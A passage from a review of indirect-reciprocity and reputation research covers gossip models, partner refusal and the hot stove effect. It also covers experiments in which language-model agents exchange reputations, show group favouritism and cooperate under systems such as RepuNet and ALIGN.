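The two remaining norms, simple standing and stern judging, also almost disappeared, partly because a defector gains a good reputation by refusing to help another defector. In a population with equal numbers of norm followers, agents that always help and agents that always refuse, followers of simple standing considered 31% of the defectors good, and followers of stern judging considered 50% good, as expected from the coin-toss calculation. Followers of "judging" survived, but only because they came to consider everyone bad and never helped.

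Consistent standing works like stern judging, except that a bad agent that meets another bad agent must help it. This gives agents with a bad reputation more ways to recover. Even so, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65%. When every agent followed consistent standing, cooperation fell below 70% once the error rate passed 5%, even if everyone saw every donation. Hilbe and colleagues explain that these populations always recover from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors occur before they finish.

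Standing and staying failed in a different way. When nearly everyone follows one of these norms, agents that always help can spread. Defectors then exploit these helpers and take over until followers of the norm return.

### How much gossip restores agreement

The agents in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations never talk to each other. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2023), agents first judge every other agent on one randomly chosen donation, then gossip before they judge again. In each round of gossip, every agent picks a random peer for each target and adopts that peer's opinion, without averaging it with its own or checking whether the peer is reliable.

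Gossip of this kind adds no new evidence, and on average it leaves the share of good opinions about a target unchanged. But two agents sometimes pick the same peer, and then they agree. In a population of *N* agents this happens with probability 1 ÷ *N* in each round, so after *T* rounds the chance that two agents disagree has shrunk by a factor of about

*e*^(−τ), with τ = *T* ÷ *N*

Kawakatsu and colleagues also study a second form of gossip, in which one randomly chosen agent is the source for everyone. Each agent adopts the source's opinion with probability *Q* and otherwise keeps its own. This reduces disagreement to 1 − *Q*² times its previous level, so a given *Q* has the same effect as some value of τ.

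They then ask when a population of "discriminators", which help good agents and refuse bad ones, can resist agents that always help or always refuse. Under stern judging, with *x* for the ratio *b* ÷ *c*, there are two conditions:

*x* > *x*\*, where *x*\* = 1 ÷ ((1 − 2*u*)(1 − *v*))

τ > τ\*, where τ\* = log[(2 − *x* ÷ (*x* − 1 ÷ (2 − 2*u*))) × *x* ÷ (*x* − *x*\*)]

Here *u* is the probability of a wrong judgement and *v* the probability that an agent fails to help when it means to. The condition on *x* would apply even if everyone agreed. The condition on τ gives the minimum amount of gossip. If both error rates are 2%, τ\* is 0.12 when *b* is five times *c*, 0.21 when it is three times *c*, and 0.82 when it is 1.2 times *c*.

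The amount of peer gossip needed to sustain cooperation grows with the population. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a population of 100 needs about 21 rounds of gossip before each new round of judgement, and a population of 1,000 needs about 208. A single source is much more efficient. If each agent has a 43% chance of consulting it, the effect is the same at any population size.

A population can reach the threshold without most of its agents helping. The table gives the average share of good opinions in a population of discriminators, calculated from Kawakatsu and colleagues' equations with both error rates at 2%.

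| τ | Rounds of gossip among 100 agents | Equivalent chance of consulting a single source | Share of good opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.12 | 12 | 34% | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 57% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 100 | 80% | 0.90 |
| no limit | no limit | 100% | 0.96 |

When *b* is five times *c*, discriminators can keep defectors out once τ reaches just under 0.12, but at that level they still refuse each other almost half the time. For 90% of opinions to be good, they need about eight times as much gossip. A population that starts with many defectors may never reach cooperation, because universal refusal is also stable.

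In the model, copying an opinion makes agents agree but does not make the opinion more likely to be right. Gossip helps because a donor and its observers then share the same mistakes, so the observers understand why the donor refused to help. The discounting methods in TRAVOS and similar models, by contrast, are designed only to make estimates accurate.

Random errors in passing on opinions increase the amount of gossip that cooperation requires, but biased errors can reduce it. If agents sometimes turn bad reports into good ones, cooperation becomes easier under all three norms Kawakatsu and colleagues studied (stern judging, simple standing and shunning). Under stern judging, when noise is high, a strong bias toward bad reports helps too, because it also leads agents to the same opinion. These results assume that everyone has the same bias toward every target. An agent that lies about its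 rivals and praises its allies would create disagreement, and Kawakatsu and colleagues cite earlier work in which lying gossipers sometimes did better than honest ones while undermining cooperation.

### When opinions are independent

Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, prove that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if agents' opinions are statistically independent, as they are without gossip or shared observation.

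Suppose A is about to help or refuse B while F1 watches. F1's judgement of A will depend on what A does and on F1's opinion of B. If opinions are independent, A can't predict F1's opinion of B from its own. A therefore can't improve its reputation by choosing whom to help, and only how often it helps matters. If A gains more from helping, on average, than it gives up, it should always help. Otherwise it should never help. Refusing only the agents it considers bad is never better than both always helping and never helping.

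Under stern judging, helping raises A's chance of a good reputation by (1 − 2μ)(2*h* − 1) on average, where *h* is the share of good opinions. When *h* falls to one half, helping no longer improves A's reputation. The proof compares one norm with one rival strategy at a time, so it doesn't rule out a stable mixture of several strategies.

Murase and Hilbe measure how closely opinions match by the probability that F1 considers B good, given that A does. This probability equals the overall share of good opinions when opinions are independent, and 1 when they are fully shared. Gossip and shared observation put a population between these values, and cooperation becomes easier to sustain as the probability rises. This explains why stern judging did best in earlier studies that assumed shared opinions and very badly in those that did not.

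Pires and colleagues found the same reversal with norms taken from language models. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help, and asked whether that person was good or bad. Nearly all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them, but they differed about bad people. Most models' norms fell between image scoring and simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and its norm produced the most cooperation in simulations with shared opinions but almost none with private ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, close to image scoring, led to moderate cooperation that depended much less on whether opinions were shared.

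Another response to private opinions is to judge agents on more than one act. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that do this. Lab Manager reports that the researchers call their method "look twice, forgive once". If an observer misjudges 5% of acts and condemns an agent only when two acts both look bad, it wrongly condemns an agent that always helps good agents 0.25% of the time instead of 5%. But an agent that always refuses good agents escapes condemnation 9.75% of the time instead of 5%.

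In most of these models, agents choose among a few strategies that the researchers wrote. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) instead examines whether agents can discover reputation-based cooperation from their payoffs alone, without the reputation reward that Wu and Silva's agents received.

### Graded opinions, friends and doubt

The theory leaves out much of what the earlier sections describe. It usually treats an opinion as either good or bad, with no measure of reliability or uncertainty, so an agent that has seen one donation is as sure of its opinion as one that has seen a hundred.

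*Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* allows graded opinions and graded help. Cooperation in this model requires a higher ratio of *b* to *c* if opinions respond weakly to what agents see or help responds weakly to opinions. Long memories make estimates more accurate, but they can weaken the incentive to cooperate because each act changes the estimate less. Suppose that donors know B's last *m* donations and set their level of help to the share in which B helped. One more act of help by B raises this share by 1 ÷ *m* for the next *m* times B receives. With γ = 0.9, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, this increase is worth 2.7 to B if *m* is 1, 1.25 if *m* is 10 and 0.70 if *m* is 20. The last value is less than *c*, so B has no incentive to help when donors average over 20 donations.

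Kawakatsu and colleagues also leave out friends. Their agents copy the opinions of random peers, whereas Sreenivas and Rao's agents listen mostly to friends who already agree with them. Listening this way does little to resolve disagreements. If A and F1 think B is bad and F2 thinks B is good, A will listen mostly to F1 and keep refusing to cooperate with B, and F2 will keep seeing the refusal as unjustified. Kawakatsu and colleagues leave open how cooperation would fare if gossip stayed within subgroups and the population split into camps with different opinions of the same agent.

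Doubt could reduce disagreement or make it worse. In Sreenivas and Rao's model, disappointed agents move toward the views of others, which should help to restore agreement. But satisfied agents gradually stop listening, which could undermine cooperation, since in Kawakatsu and colleagues' model it lasts only if agents keep gossiping.

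## Exclusion of partners with a bad reputation

In the theory of indirect reciprocity, opinions are mostly either good or bad, so a donor knows whom to refuse. A trust model produces a number instead, so the assessor needs a rule for deciding when that number is low enough to refuse a partner.

### From an estimate to a refusal

Agents usually refuse partners who score below a threshold. In Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion's *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners*, players keep updating the payoff they expect from each possible partner and use it to choose partners and refuse offers. Mutual cooperation emerged faster than when everyone had to play everyone else. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, most populations evolved almost full cooperation. But some ended with every agent isolated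 when the threshold was so strict that agents tolerated few defections, or when refusal and isolation carried only small penalties.

Refusing a single deal is the mildest response to a low estimate of the target's trustworthiness, because the assessor can decide differently next time. If the assessor cuts ties with the target, it also loses a witness about other agents. If it warns others, agents with no complaint of their own may refuse the target too.

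A threshold also limits what the assessor can learn. If F2 deals with B only while its beta mean for B is at least one half, it stops as soon as bad dealings outnumber good ones. F2 could then never have collected its record of 6 good and 14 bad dealings. It would have stopped after 6 good and 7 bad dealings at the latest, with an estimate of 0.47 instead of 0.32. The record of a refused agent always ends just below the threshold, so it doesn't show how bad the agent is.

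### Why a wrong refusal lasts

If A overrates B, A keeps dealing with B and discovers the mistake, but if A underrates B, A refuses to deal with B and learns nothing more. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They show that any process that repeats successes becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones.

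This can happen even if the assessor doesn't refuse B completely. Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains when a learner only reduces its contact with an option it thinks is worse. An assessor that gives B one order a month instead of ten still corrects a low opinion more slowly than a high one.

People seem to make the same mistake and trust each other too little. In *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when accurate estimates earned them money. Participants who learned how every stranger would have behaved were less cynical than those who learned this only about the strangers they had trusted.

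### One shared record or ten private ones

A simple calculation shows how often a threshold excludes a good partner. Suppose the target behaves well 70% of the time, independently in each dealing, and the assessor deals with it while good dealings are at least as many as bad ones. Let *x* be the probability that bad dealings ever outnumber good ones. The first dealing is bad with probability 0.3, and the assessor then refuses at once. If the first dealing is good, the record has to fall by two steps instead of one, which happens with probability *x*². Therefore

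*x* = 0.3 + 0.7*x*²

The solutions are 1 and 3/7, and the smaller one applies because the record tends to rise. The assessor therefore permanently refuses this good partner about 43% of the time, and 70% of these refusals follow the first dealing.

If the target behaves well only 30% of the time, the record falls by 0.4 per dealing on average. The assessor refuses once the record has fallen by one step, which takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 dealings.

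The table compares ways for ten assessors to decide together. In the last row, they take turns dealing with the target and pass on their refusals rather than their records.

| How the ten assessors decide | Chance that all ten refuse the 70% target | Average number that refuse it | Total dealings the 30% target gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses a private record | 0.02% | 4.3 | 25 |
| All use one pooled record | 43% | 4.3 | 2.5 |
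| All use one pooled record, and refuse when bad dealings lead by three | 7.9% | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| Each keeps a private record, but one refusal binds everyone | 99.6% | 10 | 1.4 |

Pooling their records lets the assessors exclude the bad target ten times faster. On average, 4.3 of the ten assessors wrongly refuse the good target, whether or not they pool. With private records, some assessors almost always keep dealing with it, but with a pooled record, either all ten refuse it or none does. Once all ten refuse, nobody is left to correct the mistake.

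A higher threshold avoids much of this. If the assessors refuse only when bad dealings outnumber good ones by *k*, the chance of a mistake is (3/7)^*k* and the bad target gets 2.5*k* dealings on average. A lead of three produces fewer mistakes than private records, with less than a third as many dealings with the bad target. A lead of ten gives the same 0.02% chance and 25 dealings as ten private records.

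Groups can also make this mistake without sharing any records. *Information Sampling, Belief Synchronization, and Collective Illusions* presents a model in which people are more likely to try popular options. If by chance most of them come to dislike the best option, they rarely try it again, so their opinions stay the same.

The calculation assumes that the target treats everyone alike. In the running example, the pooled record has 18 good dealings and 22 bad ones, so the whole group would refuse B. A and F1 would lose a partner that treated them well in 10 of 14 dealings.

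An assessor also has little reason to check whether a refusal was a mistake. If A can easily find another partner as good as B, A loses almost nothing by refusing B, and B bears nearly all of the loss.

### When recommendations shut out good partners

Cinar and Bingol (2019), in *Getting recommendation is not always better*, simulated assessors that ask others about strangers. Each population had 50 cooperators, which cooperated 90% of the time, and 50 defectors, which cooperated 10% of the time. The simulation invited random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, on average 30 times per pair, and they played only if both agents accepted. An agent refused any partner whose beta mean was one half or lower.

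If a cooperator had no record of its partner, it asked the agents it remembered, and it played if none of them knew the partner. The study used Marsh's three types. Optimists went by the best report, pessimists by the worst and realists by the average. Cooperators of a fourth type, and all the defectors, never asked. Each agent could remember only a limited number of others, and when its memory was full, it forgot one it considered a cooperator.

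Cooperators that never asked earned more than defectors once they could remember about 30% of the population. Among the agents that asked, realists and pessimists needed only about 25%, and optimists about 35%. Realists did best overall. But when agents could remember only about 20%, all three types did worse than cooperators that never asked.

Cinar and Bingol explain that memories of this size held almost only supposed defectors, because agents forgot cooperators first. Agents therefore had only bad opinions to pass on. If a cooperator happened to defect in its first game with a partner, that partner remembered it as a defector, while partners it had treated well soon forgot it. Even optimists then refused to play with it, because they heard no good reports to offset the bad one.

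Because of the same selection, cooperators with small memories got their advice mostly from agents they considered defectors. This did no extra harm only because every agent in the simulation reported honestly. Cinar and Bingol note that real defectors might not be honest.

Even with larger memories, pessimists had to ask about the same agent again at its next invitation, because they refused to play after a single bad report and so never gathered their own record of that agent. They evaluated reports about 95,000 times per simulation even when they could remember everyone, and just under 80% of their judgements were right. Realists' judgements were almost all correct once they could remember 40% of the population.

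The worst report is unreliable here. Under this threshold, a partner that plays long enough with a 90% cooperator will come to consider it a defector with a probability of 0.2. A pessimist that asks ten such partners therefore hears at least one bad report 89% of the time, although the average of the ten reports is rarely wrong.

Under the usual payoffs, an agent never scores more by refusing to play than by playing, but refusing still puts cooperators ahead of defectors because defectors miss out on the 5 points they would get by exploiting a cooperator.

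### Exclusion in human groups

Unlike Cinar and Bingol's defectors, people can change their behaviour, and Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, tested whether exclusion makes them cooperate more. The 216 participants took part in nine sessions of 24. In each round, each member of a four-person group divided ten points, worth 2.5 cents each, between themselves and a group fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and shared it equally, so participants got back only half a point for each point they gave.

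Each participant played six rounds of three games, with new partners in every round:

- In the basic game, participants saw what each partner had given and then moved on.
- In the gossip game, they could also send a note about one of their partners to that person's next group.
- In the third game, participants read these notes and could then vote to exclude someone from their new group. Two votes were enough, and the excluded person sat out the round and earned nothing.

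When a group excluded someone, the experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.5 instead of 2. Each point contributed still returned half a point to the giver, but three people who contributed everything earned 15 points each, whereas four would have earned 20 each.

| | Basic game | Gossip | Gossip and exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points given over six rounds, out of 60 | 17.54 | 29.79 | 42.89 |
| Points given in the first round, out of 10 | 4.91 | 6.01 | 6.80 |
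| Change over the six rounds | fell | fell | rose |

The last column counts an excluded person's contribution as zero, so people who were allowed to play gave about eight points per round. Nobody had a reputation yet in the first round, so the difference there shows that the threat of exclusion alone had some effect. Gossip without exclusion raised contributions, but they still declined. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that people who read about a low contributor in their new group may hold back for fear of exploitation, because they have no other way to protect themselves.

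Participants used more than 80% of their chances to write notes, and they wrote more about people who had given less than their group's average. One more good note, or one fewer bad note, reduced the odds of exclusion by at least 70%. Groups never excluded their highest contributors.

Excluded people gave 2.86 more points in the round after their exclusion than in the round before it, while others gave 0.26 more over the same period. Exclusion probably didn't cause all of this difference, because groups excluded people who had given little, and these people had more room to increase their contributions. But participants who gave less than half of their points in the first round raised their average contribution from 2.67 in that round to 7.84 by the sixth.

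Exclusion lowered earnings at first because smaller groups produced less. Individual earnings became the highest of the three games only in the fifth round, and group earnings only in the sixth. In a shorter game, the gains from exclusion might not have made up for the early losses.

### Refusing, defecting or punishing

An agent that knows about a bad partner can also defect against it or give up some of its own payoff to punish it. Giardini and colleagues compared these responses in a 2014 simulation (*Punishment and Gossip*) of a similar group game. Each agent started with 50 points and could put one point into a pool, which the simulation tripled and shared among the group. Groups had 5 to 50 members and changed at every step. Some agents always contributed, some never did, and others changed their behaviour when they detected too many free-riders.

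Punishers gave up 0.2 or 1 point to take 2 or 5 points from a free-rider. With the larger penalty, cooperation reached 100% in groups of every size. Giardini and colleagues think this is because the simulation removed free-riders who ran out of points and did not replace them. Punishment therefore worked here by permanently excluding free-riders.

Gossipers told each other who had failed to contribute and used this information before playing. In one version, they contributed nothing when their group contained too many known free-riders. Cooperation declined in groups of every size, and more gossip sped up the decline. In the other version, they refused to play in such groups. Cooperation stayed close to 70% on average and was higher in small groups.

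The norms in the previous section help to explain the difference. An agent that withholds its contribution because of one free-rider also harms the cooperators in its group, who see only that it gave nothing. Image scoring has the same weakness, since refusing to help a bad agent damages the donor's own reputation. An agent that sits out makes no contribution decision that the others could count as a defection. Large groups with both punishers and refusing gossipers reached full cooperation except when punishment was costly and the penalty small.

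### Newcomers and group favouritism

A newcomer is in nearly the same position as an agent that everyone refuses, because nobody has dealt with either recently. It can never build a good record if assessors demand one before the first dealing. Cinar and Bingol's agents accept any agent that nobody knows, but this also helps cheats that return under new names. SPORAS discourages such returns by starting every user's reputation at zero.

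Assessors can instead judge newcomers by their group, as REGRET does with its default ratings for roles and companies, but this risks excluding the whole group. Suppose A keeps one record for all ten agents of a company, and each behaves well 70% of the time. The pooling calculation gives a 43% chance that A will end up refusing all ten, including some it has never dealt with.

Favouritism can also arise between groups that behave equally well. According to *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, bad first impressions last longer than good ones but are more likely to change if people keep meeting. Suppose A must work with members of its own group but can refuse outsiders, and everyone behaves well 70% of the time. A's estimates for its own members will approach 0.7, while its estimates for 43% of outsiders will stay below one half. A's evidence would then wrongly favour its own group.

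Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, studied favouritism in societies of language-model agents. In the basic design, eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names divided points among their peers for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Agents could keep points for themselves in only one of the two versions, where giving points away left them with fewer.

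When agents could not keep the points for themselves, group names alone caused strong favouritism. Among the twelve OpenAI models that showed this clearly, members of the agent's own group got a median of about 6 points more than outsiders. When agents could keep the points, the difference fell to about 2. Ten rounds of shared history added 3.5 to 8 points for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and agents also favoured strangers who only shared their group's name.

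Chen replaced the real history with scripted ones to find the cause. When agents had seen everyone divide points evenly, favouritism almost disappeared. When they had seen their own group favour the other group, all 15 models did the same. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they observed rather than develop lasting loyalty. Even GPT-6 Astra, which split points evenly in nearly all its decisions after real histories, favoured its own group by 5.6 points after a scripted history of favouritism.

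In another test, the member of the agent's own group had always been stingy to it, and the outsider had always been generous. The 11 stronger models gave more to the outsider, while the four weakest still favoured their own group. Individual records can therefore override group reputation, but only if the agent has one. On 11 of the 15 models, agents gave about nine points to an established member of their group and about one to a newcomer. The size of these effects depends on the prompt, and one rewording removed the effect of history on some weaker models, so Chen makes the strong claim only for nine models.

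### Ways back

The experiments by Feinberg and colleagues and by Giardini and colleagues did not allow permanent refusal. Giardini and colleagues' gossipers could not refuse twice in a row. In Feinberg and colleagues' experiment with people, exclusion lasted one round, and participants could write notes only about people they had just played with, so a person returning from exclusion joined a group that had received no notes about them. These results support temporary exclusion but don't show what happens when a bad reputation lasts. Lasting bad reputations may be why equality fell in Wu and Silva's Harvest game when everyone shared opinions.

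Letting old records fade seems an obvious remedy, but it depends on how they fade. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a marketplace of language-model agents in which each agent's reputation starts at 1 and changes with every trade:

new reputation = 0.9 × old reputation + 0.1 × latest outcome

The outcome is 1 for a successful trade and 0 for a defection. If agents refused partners with a reputation below 0.5, seven defections in a row would exclude an agent by lowering its reputation to 0.48. One successful trade would raise it to 0.53, but a refused agent can't make that trade, so its reputation stays at 0.48. The forgetting factor in the Beta Reputation System has the same limitation, because it applies only when new feedback arrives.

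Records can instead fade with time. Suppose an assessor's counts halve every month. After one bad dealing with a stranger, the stranger's beta mean is 0.33, and it rises to 0.40, 0.44 and 0.47 over the next three months. Because the mean approaches one half without reaching it, an assessor with a threshold of one half would never deal with the stranger again, while one with a threshold of 0.45 would do so after three months.

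The assessor could also erase the record and start again. A target that behaves well 70% of the time then needs 1.75 starts on average before the assessor stops refusing it. But each new start with a target that behaves well 30% of the time adds 1.75 bad dealings on average. Denrell and March describe a general form of this trade-off, in which slower, less precise or more forgetful learning reduces the hot stove effect but also makes learners stay longer with options that really are poor.

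In Cinar and Bingol's simulation, forgetting defectors first was a bad strategy. Cooperators that never asked for reports had to remember more than half of the population to get ahead of defectors, compared with about 30% when they forgot cooperators first. The defectors cooperated only 10% of the time, so giving them a second chance was rarely worthwhile.

Occasional trials can also let an excluded partner regain acceptance. Kamvar and colleagues, for example, gave peers with a score of zero a 10% chance of selection. Suppose a target behaves well in 70% of its dealings, and an assessor refuses it when its record shows one more bad dealing than good, but still accepts one invitation in ten. Good dealings will catch up after 2.5 trials on average, or about 25 invitations. If ten assessors share the record, one assessor's trials can lead all ten to accept the target again, but that assessor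 bears the risk alone and may prefer to leave the trials to others.

Chen also tested what restores relations after a betrayal. For five rounds, two members of an agent's group targeted it while the rest of the group went along with it. On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave much less to group members who had not targeted it, and on most models it kept eight or nine of its ten points. After three uneventful rounds, its attachment to the group had not recovered.

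In the round after the betrayal, the two offenders apologized or returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. All three responses increased the agent's favouritism toward its own group compared with doing nothing, and the reprimand had the largest effect on 14 of the 15 models. With GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism 15 rounds after the betrayal was 2.3 points if nothing was done, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand.

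None of these responses led agents to forgive the offenders themselves. With the stronger models, victims still gave the offenders almost nothing 15 rounds later, even after an apology or repayment. The experiment didn't test whether offenders could earn back a victim's trust through a longer run of good behaviour.

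## Language-model agents that pass on opinions in words

In the models described so far, agents exchange ratings, counts or numerical opinions, and a formula merges them. Agents that run on language models can exchange sentences. F2 might tell A, "I have dealt with B twenty times, and fourteen times the goods came late." A program puts this sentence into A's prompt, next to A's own notes about B and the rules of the game, and the language model writes a decision. The influence of F2's report depends on how the language model responds to the whole prompt, because nobody has set a weight for the report.

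A sentence can include information that a count leaves out. If A doesn't mind late deliveries, it can tell from F2's sentence that it would have accepted most of F2's bad dealings. With BLADE, A would need many dealings with agents that F2 had also rated to learn this. But a sentence can also be vaguer than a count. If F2 wrote only that B often lets people down, A couldn't tell whether F2 had dealt with B four times or twenty.

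An early experiment gave language-model agents information about each other's behaviour without any gossip. In 2024 Vallinder and Hughes let populations of twelve agents, all running the same model, play a donation game for twelve rounds. As *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes, each agent wrote its strategy as a single sentence. Six agents survived each generation, and six new ones wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o, and often collapsed with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Runs with the same model also ended differently, which Vallinder and Hughes attribute to sensitivity to starting conditions. Zhu and colleagues object that the agents had central access to other agents' dealings, and that the game had a fixed end, so self-interested agents had no lasting reason to help.

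### RepuNet: a reputation as text and a score

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built LR2, added gossip between agents in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). In their system, RepuNet, each agent keeps a short description of every agent it has met or heard about and a score from −1 to +1, both written by the language model. For the score, the model divides a total of 1 among five levels from "very bad" to "very good", based on the target's honesty, willingness to help and competence. Each agent also records its own reputation as it thinks others see it.

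After each meeting, the model receives the old record and an account of the new meeting and writes a new record. This works like a running average, but how far one meeting moves the score depends on the model. The number of past dealings is lost unless the text includes it, so A's record of B after four dealings could look much like F2's record after twenty. The score can also hide conflicting evidence. On any evenly spaced scale, an agent rated half "very bad" and half "very good" gets the same score as one rated entirely "neutral".

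Gossip follows these steps:

1. After a meeting, an agent decides whether to gossip about its partner, based on its own character description and how satisfied it was. It chooses one listener from its network.
2. The listener summarizes the message and rates its credibility on a five-point scale. The rating depends on the gossiper's reputation and on the share of earlier gossip that the listener found hard to believe.
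3. The listener writes a new record of the target that takes this rating into account.
4. If the listener already has a tie to the target, it decides whether to keep it.

The credibility rating is the closest thing in RepuNet to an explicit weight. Like the Beta Reputation System, it treats fair dealing as a sign of good advice, whereas TRAVOS compares an adviser's earlier reports with what happened afterwards.

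A tie to another agent means the assessor is willing to deal with it again. An agent can form a tie only after a meeting, so gossip can cut a tie to a known partner but cannot create one to a stranger. If F1 praises an agent that A has never met, A's record of that agent improves, but the two still have to meet some other way before A can form a tie. Referrals in FIRE, by contrast, exist to lead agents to others they don't know.

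### What gossip added in RepuNet

Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The prompts described ten of them as self-interested and ten as altruistic. The agents started without any ties and played three games:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they met in pairs and played for the usual payoffs.
- In the energy game, each agent decided whether to join a voluntary programme to save electricity, and could change its mind after every five rounds of conversation.
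- In the investment game, one agent proposed how to divide the returns. If the other accepted, it invested its money, which doubled, and the first agent then either kept to the agreement or broke it.

The table shows the average cooperation rates over the last five rounds of five runs.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy game | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
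| Reputation without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip without reputation | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Most of the gain in cooperation came from first-hand judgements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputations based only on agents' own meetings raised cooperation by 0.81, and adding gossip raised it by another 0.03. In the other two games, gossip added 0.04 and 0.02. These gains from gossip are about as large as the margins of error that Ren and colleagues report. But cooperation was already between 0.81 and 0.96 without gossip, so gossip had little room to improve it.

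An agent's own experience and the opinions of others can partly replace each other. Gossip without stored reputations raised cooperation from 0.09 to 0.46 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although results varied widely between runs. In FIRE's first experiment, witness reports stopped helping once consumers had enough experience of their own. An agent in a group of 20 can soon meet most of the others, so a larger population would better test how much gossip helps.

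In this table's "reputation" condition, agents kept a record of their own standing as well as opinions of others, and used the reputations to decide which ties to keep. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

Even if all ten altruistic agents always cooperated, the self-interested agents would have had to cooperate 86% of the time for the overall rate to reach 0.93. Without reputation or gossip, the overall rate was 0.09, so the altruists cooperated at most 18% of the time, and most of them must have stopped cooperating too. RepuNet also raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with two other models, from 0.10 to 0.95 with Qwen3 Plus and from 0.25 to 0.95 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

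A sentiment classifier for short texts rated about 90% of the gossip in the energy game as positive. Ren and colleagues conclude that language-model agents, unlike people, prefer to share good news. A simpler explanation is that there was mostly good news to share, since 85% of agents were taking part in the programme by the end. Showing a preference would require comparing how often agents gossip after good and bad meetings. Positive gossip also has little effect on the network in RepuNet, because it can't form new ties.

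### ALIGN: public messages in five tones

Zhu and colleagues criticize RepuNet for including altruistic agents. In their system, ALIGN (2026), they prompt every agent to maximize its own long-term payoff. They prove that gossip can sustain cooperation in a donation game, and they use ALIGN to test whether language models reach that outcome.

The agent that receives or is refused help writes a message about the donor. It first chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and then writes up to 150 words. The message goes into a permanent log that all agents can read. Before acting, each agent receives a prompt with its private memory of past rounds, the whole public log and the rules, then writes a short justification and its decision. In the main experiments, the prompt also included instructions for checking whether a strategy is an equilibrium.

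Nine agents played the donation game with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Each agent had four chances to give and four to receive. The prompt described the game as endless, although the researchers stopped it after 36 donations. Every pair met only once, so a donor never had direct experience of the recipient. It had to rely on the log, and could use its private memory only to judge the agents that had written the messages.

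The table shows the share of donors that helped. The last two columns come from a test in which agents could send only a 0 or a 1 instead of a message. Zhu and colleagues classify the last four models as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | No gossip | Messages in words | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
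| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The four reasoning models never helped without gossip, but with it they helped in 69% to 100% of rounds. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with five agents, they cooperated 49% to 100% of the time with gossip and never without it. Two chat models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick, cooperated only 23% and 17% of the time in that game with gossip.

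The reasoning models mostly followed the incentives in the prompt. When the prompt stated how many rounds the donation game would last, they helped at most 2% of the time even with gossip, while GPT-4o mini helped 96% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also lowered the discount factor to 0.1, which is below the *c* ÷ *b* of 0.2, so cooperation was no longer in an agent's interest. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode then never helped and o4-mini almost never did, but GPT-4o mini always helped. Kimi K2 was an exception among the reasoning models and helped 52% of the time. GPT-4o mini's high rate in the table is therefore weak evidence that gossip gave it a reason to cooperate.

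Gossip had mixed effects in two more complex settings. In an investment game, agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode invested nothing without gossip and 70% of their money with it, but agents running Kimi K2 invested nothing either way. In a market with six sellers and six buyers, sellers could save money by supplying poor quality, and buyers could choose between a cheap standard product and an expensive customized one. Sellers running o4-mini supplied high quality 82% of the time even without gossip.

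When buyers could gossip, sellers run by Kimi K2 offered high quality 99% of the time, up from 26%, because of their reputations. But the buyers were slow to trust them and chose the customized product only 38% of the time, and the sellers' average payoff fell from 1.05 to 0.76.

### One bit in place of a message

Language models already know what words mean, but agents have to agree on what a single digit means. When Zhu and colleagues replaced messages with an unexplained 0 or 1, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. In one example, a donor on o4-mini refused to help because the signals had no agreed meaning, so receiving a good one might not bring it help later. The recipient still sent a 0 for the refusal, as a convention would have required.

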